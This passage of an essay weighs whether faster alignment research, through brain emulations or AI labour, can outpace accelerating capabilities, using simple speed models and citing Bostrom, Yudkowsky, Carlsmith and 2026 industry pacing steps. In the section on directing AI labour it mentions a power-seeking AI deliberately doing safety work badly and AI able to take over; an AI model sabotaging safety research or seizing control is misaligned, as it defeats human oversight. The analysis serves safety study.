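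Fast researchers could also make slow reviewers' work easier. At s = 50, an emulation could spend a subjective year making one argument easier to check, by shortening it, listing its assumptions and putting as much of it as possible into a form that a computer can verify. Her reviewer would wait about a week. The laboratory would have to reward her for this instead of for fifty more papers, and the reviewer would still have to judge whether the listed assumptions were true.

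## Would a speed-up help alignment more than it hastens advanced AI?

Most things that speed up alignment research can also speed up capabilities research. Suppose advanced AI is T years away at the present pace. If capabilities research goes c times as fast, advanced AI arrives in T/c calendar years. If alignment researchers think s times as fast and never have to wait for anything, they get through

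s × T/c = sT/c

subjective years before then. Without any speed-up they would have had T, so they gain only if s is larger than c. With six years left (T = 6), some combinations give these results:

| s | c | Calendar years left | Subjective years left | Subjective years added by a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

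The last column follows from adding a delay of D calendar years:

s × (T/c + D) = sT/c + sD

Delay and faster thinking therefore each make the other more valuable. When capabilities gain more than alignment (s = 2, c = 3), a one-year delay restores the two subjective years that the speed-up took away.

Waiting for experiments and approvals makes the balance worse for alignment. Suppose the work includes two calendar years of waiting that nobody can shorten. If advanced AI is six years away without a speed-up, researchers have four years left for thinking. Now suppose they think three times as fast (s = 3), but advanced AI arrives in half the time (c = 2). After two years of waiting, they have only one calendar year left, in which they can do three subjective years of thinking. That is a year less than they would have had without the speed-up, even though s is larger than c.

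METR estimates that AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, which suggests a value for c at that one company. Alignment research there would have to have sped up at least as much to break even, and nobody has measured whether it has.

### Bostrom on risk and the pace of change

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates two kinds of risk that speed affects differently. People face a *state risk* for as long as they stay in a certain situation, so the total danger grows with time. Asteroid strikes are an example. A *step risk* comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and depends on how well prepared people are when they make it. Reaching the transition sooner doesn't make it safer, just as running across a minefield doesn't make treading on a mine less likely.

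Greater human intelligence would speed up both the arrival of superintelligence and the preparations for it. If it sped up both equally, superintelligence would arrive earlier, but people would be just as well prepared. Bostrom thinks it would help the preparations more, because people have to work out how to control a superintelligence by foresight, whereas they can build one partly by trial and error. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, also lists the objection that enhanced minds are themselves a possible path to superintelligence.

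Bostrom is more pessimistic about faster computers. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes from the reading group on his book, he argues that better hardware would bring advanced AI sooner and let developers build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. That would raise c but have little effect on s.

Delay also prolongs exposure to state risks. If dangers unrelated to AI have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilization each year, a two-year delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, and it is worth having if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. Bostrom considers state risks small by comparison, but Kenzi Amodei disagrees in the same notes. She points out that astronomers see no trace of other civilizations. An AI that had escaped its makers and spread through space should be as visible as a civilization that had spread, so if something usually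 stops civilizations before they spread, it is probably not AI. This argument is speculative. A more definite harm of delay is that some people will die who might have lived to benefit from the technology.

### Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that economic growth, which pays for more researchers and more computing power, would probably help unsafe AI more than "friendly AI" (FAI), an older name for advanced AI that is safe. He expected FAI to depend on mathematical insights that build on one another, while developers could assemble unsafe AI from many separate pieces. He would rather live in a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035. He did not suggest campaigning against growth, because a campaign would probably achieve very little and might be risky.

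This could happen if the parallelization exponent λ is lower for alignment than for capabilities. Suppose both fields hire ten times as many people, and λ is 0.4 for alignment and 0.8 for capabilities. Alignment then goes 2.5 times as fast and capabilities 6.3 times as fast. A deadline that was six years away now arrives in just under a year, which leaves time for only 2.4 years' worth of alignment work at the old pace.

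Wei Dai, replying to Yudkowsky, showed that growth could do harm even if it helped both fields equally. In his invented example, unsafe AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while safe AI needs 2,000 and gets one. Unsafe AI is 100 years away with no growth, but only about 35 years away if both efforts grow by 5% a year. Safety researchers finish about 100 of their 2,000 units either way, as the formula predicts when s equals c, but growth leaves about 65 fewer years in which something might change the odds. Yudkowsky added that the movement of people worried about AI was growing faster than the economy, so a delay would give it time to become a larger share of the world.

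Katja Grace objected in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013) that growth mostly lets each person get more done. A researcher whose car drives itself has more hours for research, so she can do in sequence work that several people would otherwise have shared. Growth would then be more like giving researchers extra time than taking it away, which ought to favour work that is hard to split among people.

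Yudkowsky's argument applies better to adding researchers than to speeding them up. If everyone thinks ten times as fast, no work has to be divided among more people, so λ makes no difference. But fields still differ in how much of their time is spent waiting. Suppose waiting takes up 30% of the time in capabilities research, 2% in alignment theory and 50% in safety testing. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research then goes 2.7 times as fast, theory 8.5 times and testing 1.8 times. The six years of capabilities research would take about 2.2 years, enough time for about 19 years' worth of theory at the old pace but only four years' worth of testing. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that a general increase in thinking speed could allow more theory to be done before advanced AI arrives, but less testing of real systems.

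Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted the whole argument. He argued that it depends on many claims all being true, including that advanced AI will come soon and that a theory of stable goals will decide whether it is safe. Yudkowsky admitted that the claims about how the work divides were the weakest part, but thought the case for the opposite view was even weaker.

### Directing AI labour to safety

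AI labour, unlike economic growth, has owners who can choose which field gets it. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, AI that is safe enough to use helps people make the next systems safe, measure how dangerous they are, and hold back development when necessary. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. If only capabilities research can use large amounts of AI labour, Carlsmith expects people will probably soon face systems they can't control, unless they slow development a great deal.

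A participant in a later online debate considered a favourable case in which a company has AI researchers that are as good as the top human experts, try hard to do what it wants, and work at about fifty times human speed. The company assigns 20% of them to alignment. In two months, that group does as much alignment work as 10,000 top experts would do in eight years, and in six months, as much as those experts would do in 25 years. One of Soares's 25-year chunks would fit into the six months, provided it involved no waiting. The participant thought such a company would probably be fine unless AI progress was very fast or alignment was very hard.

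The other side of that debate replied that the example assumes the answer, because it starts with AI researchers that are already aligned. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, make a similar complaint about plans to align AI in stages. They say that in these plans the problem gets solved somewhere along the way without anyone proposing how.

Carlsmith names three main ways the approach could fail. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. An AI that wants power may do safety work badly on purpose while doing capabilities work well. Any AI able to help much may also be able to take over. Sabotage is especially harmful in a race because it lowers s but not c.

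He also has practical worries that AI may learn to do capabilities research before it can do safety research, and that companies may not spend enough on safety. Capabilities research is easier to automate, because an AI agent can see at once from a benchmark score whether a change helped. It also has far more money. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), while the UK's Alignment Project had £27 million.

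For conceptual work, s is probably lower than c now, because current AI helps most with code and well-specified experiments, which make up more of capabilities research than of alignment theory. Theory needs little computing power, and that advantage will matter more once AI can do the thinking itself. Until then, companies can raise s relative to c mainly by using more of their AI labour and chips for alignment.

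### The risk of emulation research

The research needed to create brain emulations might speed up AI as well as alignment. One essay argues that this research is harmful on balance because nobody can emulate a whole brain in one step. For years, scientists would have only partial results, such as a good account of how one region learns, and AI companies could use these long before anyone could emulate a person. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem does harm, and the benefit comes only when the problem is fully solved.

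Bostrom had a similar concern about neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. Using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain scan could lead toward this kind of AI. The result might become more capable without becoming more like the person scanned, which would remove the main reason to trust it.

Suppose advanced AI is 30 years away, and ideas from an emulation programme make capabilities research 20% faster. Advanced AI then arrives in 25 years. If an emulated researcher starts work at s = 5 two years before that, the longest possible chain of thought is

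23 + 2 × 5 = 33 years

which is three years more than without the programme. If she starts only six months before, it is 27 years. She has to start at least 15 months ahead for the programme to break even, and if she comes too late, it has cost five years. Since most forecasts put human emulation after advanced AI, a loss seems more likely than a gain.

The size of that loss depends on whether AI developers can use the partial results. The essay's author thinks ordinary brain research is unlikely to produce anything dangerous soon, and says mapping the brain's wiring might even help, but does not claim expertise in neuroscience. Present AI systems have also become very capable with little help from brain scans, so 20% may be too high. The author sees a better case for emulation if another group has already worked out the brain's algorithms but not yet turned them into a dangerous AI, because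 the programme would then reveal little new.

*Superintelligence 27* points out that even if people got safely through a transition to emulations, they might still face a second hazardous transition, to advanced AI. The second might be easier, because fast emulations would be in charge of it and would have a smaller gap to bridge to the new AI than humans would.

Bostrom generally advises holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Some people are sure that brain-computer interfaces are protective because they could help humans keep up with AI. Others are just as sure they are dangerous because companies or governments could use them to influence people's minds. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence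 among the technologies worth promoting because it might reduce the danger from nanotechnology.

### Buying calendar time

Delay helps regardless of the values of s and c. *Ways to buy time* (2022) recommends that more alignment researchers work on delay instead of technical research. Its suggestions include demonstrating failures in current models, finding flaws in the safety methods that companies rely on, and persuading companies to adopt common standards. It warns that some of these efforts could backfire. For example, a meeting between safety researchers and AI developers might spread ideas that make AI more powerful.

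One objection to buying time by delaying advanced AI is that a few hundred alignment researchers can hardly slow down the tens of thousands of people building it. A commenter in a forum debate replied that the total amount of alignment work is the number of researchers times their average pace times the years they have left. If there are 300 researchers, each contributes about 0.33% of the work, so one who switches to buying time only has to lengthen the remaining time by 0.33% to break even, which is about a week if six years are left. For serial work the required delay is even shorter, because losing one researcher hardly slows it down. Still, most people may be unable to cause even a week's delay.

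The best time for a delay is probably late, when AI can do much of the alignment work. If alignment research goes 1.2 times as fast as without AI, a year's delay adds 1.2 years of work, but if it goes ten times as fast, the same delay adds ten years of work. Carlsmith calls the ideal period a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet able to overpower humanity. He isn't sure there will be one, and development might pass through it too quickly for it to matter.

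Another alignment researcher gave similar advice after describing how companies might try to align very powerful AI within a few years. The researcher put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% if companies followed such a plan in the next ten years, and called that risk unacceptable. One of the main remedies the researcher proposed was to slow down at the end, by automating research over a decade instead of one year.

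Planning to stop late is risky because companies that have been racing until then may not stop. Carlsmith grants that earlier restraint could make later restraint easier, because companies and governments would have practised it. But a pause also stops the AI systems that help with alignment from improving, so s stays at the value it had when the pause began.

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would gain time in different ways. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, the ten-year delay would give researchers at s = 3 another 30 subjective years. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a set of policy ideas that includes extending the United States' lead in AI, so that the country has more time to manage the risks of automated research. A country with a two-year lead can pause for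 up to two years without falling behind. But if it extends the lead by speeding up its own capabilities research, it shortens the time before advanced AI arrives in order to be able to pause for longer later.

### Pacing the frontier

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow down and wrote of gaining "an extra year or two". Two years at normal speed is less than a tenth of one of Soares's 25-year chunks, and researchers would need s = 12.5 to fit a whole chunk into that time. In Soares's model, though, two years made the difference between finishing the work and failing.

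The companies have since taken some steps of their own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced a training delay in a second part, published on 30 November. According to UA.News, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards and alignment. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller capabilities projects continue, so advanced AI is delayed by less than six weeks. Moving the engineers may matter more, because it should lower c and raise s for as long as they stay.

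Anthropic has also adopted a rule that favours alignment directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research into more capable systems, while alignment and security researchers can use it at once. The gain is probably small. If a new model came out every 12 weeks and made research 20% faster, the safety teams would have that advantage for a sixth of the time, which would raise their average pace by about 3% relative to capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading company. With the same release schedule and exemption for safety work, a 90-day wait would always keep alignment researchers one model ahead.

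techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of both measures. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was due to start or when it does, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. The delay was also not entirely new. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The commentary does accept that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

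A pause at one company delays advanced AI only if no competitor gets there first. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a proposed speed limit meant to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The US government has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat reports, so a binding limit may be some way off.

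Any speed limit would also need a measure of speed. In November, OpenAI published figures for how its models' perplexity had changed over time and suggested using perplexity to pace development, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It would reflect only part of c, because it doesn't capture later training that can make a model much more capable. Alignment has no comparable measure, so outsiders could see that a company was keeping to the limit without knowing whether its safety research was catching up.
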